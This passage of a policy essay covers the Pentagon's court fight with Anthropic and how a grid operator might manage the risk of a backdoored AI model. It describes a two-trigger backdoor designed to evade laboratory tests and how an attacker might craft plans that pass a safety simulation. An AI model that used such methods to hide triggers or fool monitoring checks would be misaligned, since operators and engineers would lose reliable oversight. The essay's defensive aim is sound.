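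Two courts ruled on separate designations under different laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one of the designations. The judge found that the Pentagon had acted in retaliation for the company's public criticism, not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the 2018 law that the government also used against DeepSeek. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic probably had good intentions, but reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems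 that "remain trapped in amber".

Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the law means deliberate subversion and deception, and that the law doesn't cover a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. The majority said they had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions, because the law in that case defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case.

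The Pentagon's dispute with Claude's developer was about who decides what the model will do, so a perfect record of the training data would not have resolved it. The Pentagon did not cite anything harmful in that data. An Australian ministry that relied on Claude might draw a different lesson, since it would have watched a foreign government press the developer to change its terms.

The majority's argument about new versions applies much less to the grid operator, which would hold the weights. The supplier couldn't alter or withdraw them, and a model that drafts switching plans can stay the same for several years.

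### Independent evaluation

techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for a British technology trade association, argues that a country controls an AI system only if it can check for itself what the system does. It uses the Pentagon dispute as an example. Anthropic said current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the government disagreed, and they had no shared basis for resolving the question.

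Evaluation works on any model, regardless of what the supplier discloses. The techUK article recommends testing under realistic and hostile conditions, including with inputs unlike those in the original tests, and checking whether a model is most confident when it is right. A national laboratory could test a popular model once on behalf of many operators. The article says Britain has the expertise for this, but that it is fragmented and underfunded.

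Even excellent tests can miss a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker could make this more likely by requiring two triggers at once, one of them a company name that never appears in laboratory tests. To test for such a backdoor, a national laboratory would need each operator's real site names and documents, which operators might be reluctant to hand over. Evaluation is much better at finding ordinary unreliability, which is probably the more common cause of harm for most buyers.

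### Limiting what a model can reach

A buyer can also assume that the model may be compromised and use it in a way that limits the damage from bad output. Banerjee and Aarne call this AI control, which means detecting and blocking harmful behaviour while the model is running, without first establishing whether the model is sound. This protects against all three threats and against ordinary mistakes.

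How well restrictions on a model work depends on whether someone can check its output more easily than produce it. A computer can simulate a switching plan but not an intelligence assessment, and an analyst might need to repeat the whole assessment to notice that it slightly understates an enemy's strength. Restrictions also remove some of the reason for buying the model. If engineers have to rework every plan from scratch, the operator saves nothing, and if they learn to trust the model, they may approve plans without reading them.

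### The grid operator's choice

The operator could start by asking its supplier which model the product is based on and which other models generated any of its training data. It needs these answers anyway if a law bars models from certain countries. The contract should include the answers and a promise from the supplier to keep the corpus and checkpoints for as long as the model is in service. A false answer would then be a breach of contract, even if the operator couldn't detect it at once.

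The operator should also test a model with open training, such as the smaller Olmo 3, on the same tasks. If that model drafts plans nearly as well, being able to search its training corpus could justify the slightly worse plans. The operator could search for the leaked plan and for the names of its own 500 substations, which most outsiders wouldn't know to look for. If each name appeared on 200 pages, engineers would have 100,000 pages to read, which would take about 1,700 hours at a minute each. They could reduce this by starting with pages that mention switching. The search would miss a trigger that doesn't use a substation's name, and common place names would return far too many pages.

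Whichever model it chooses, the operator should use it only to draft plans and keep it disconnected from the equipment that opens and closes breakers. A separate program can then simulate each plan step by step and reject any that would overload a line, cut off customers unexpectedly or earth a live conductor. The program applies the same rules whether a mistake came from a backdoor or an engineer. An attacker would therefore need a plan that passes the simulation but is dangerous on the real network, perhaps because the simulation has a switch in the wrong position. For this reason, the model should be unable to edit the simulation's data.

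Questions about maintenance manuals need a different safeguard, because no simulation can show that a clearance distance is wrong. The tool could display the relevant page of the manual next to each answer, so the engineer takes the figure from the manual itself.

An engineer would still approve every plan, but after a thousand good ones even a careful person may stop looking closely. The operator could occasionally slip a faulty plan into the queue, before any crew could act on it, and record how often engineers catch it. It should also log every request and draft. If somebody publishes a trigger for this model years later, the operator could search the log to see whether it had ever appeared and what the model wrote when it did.
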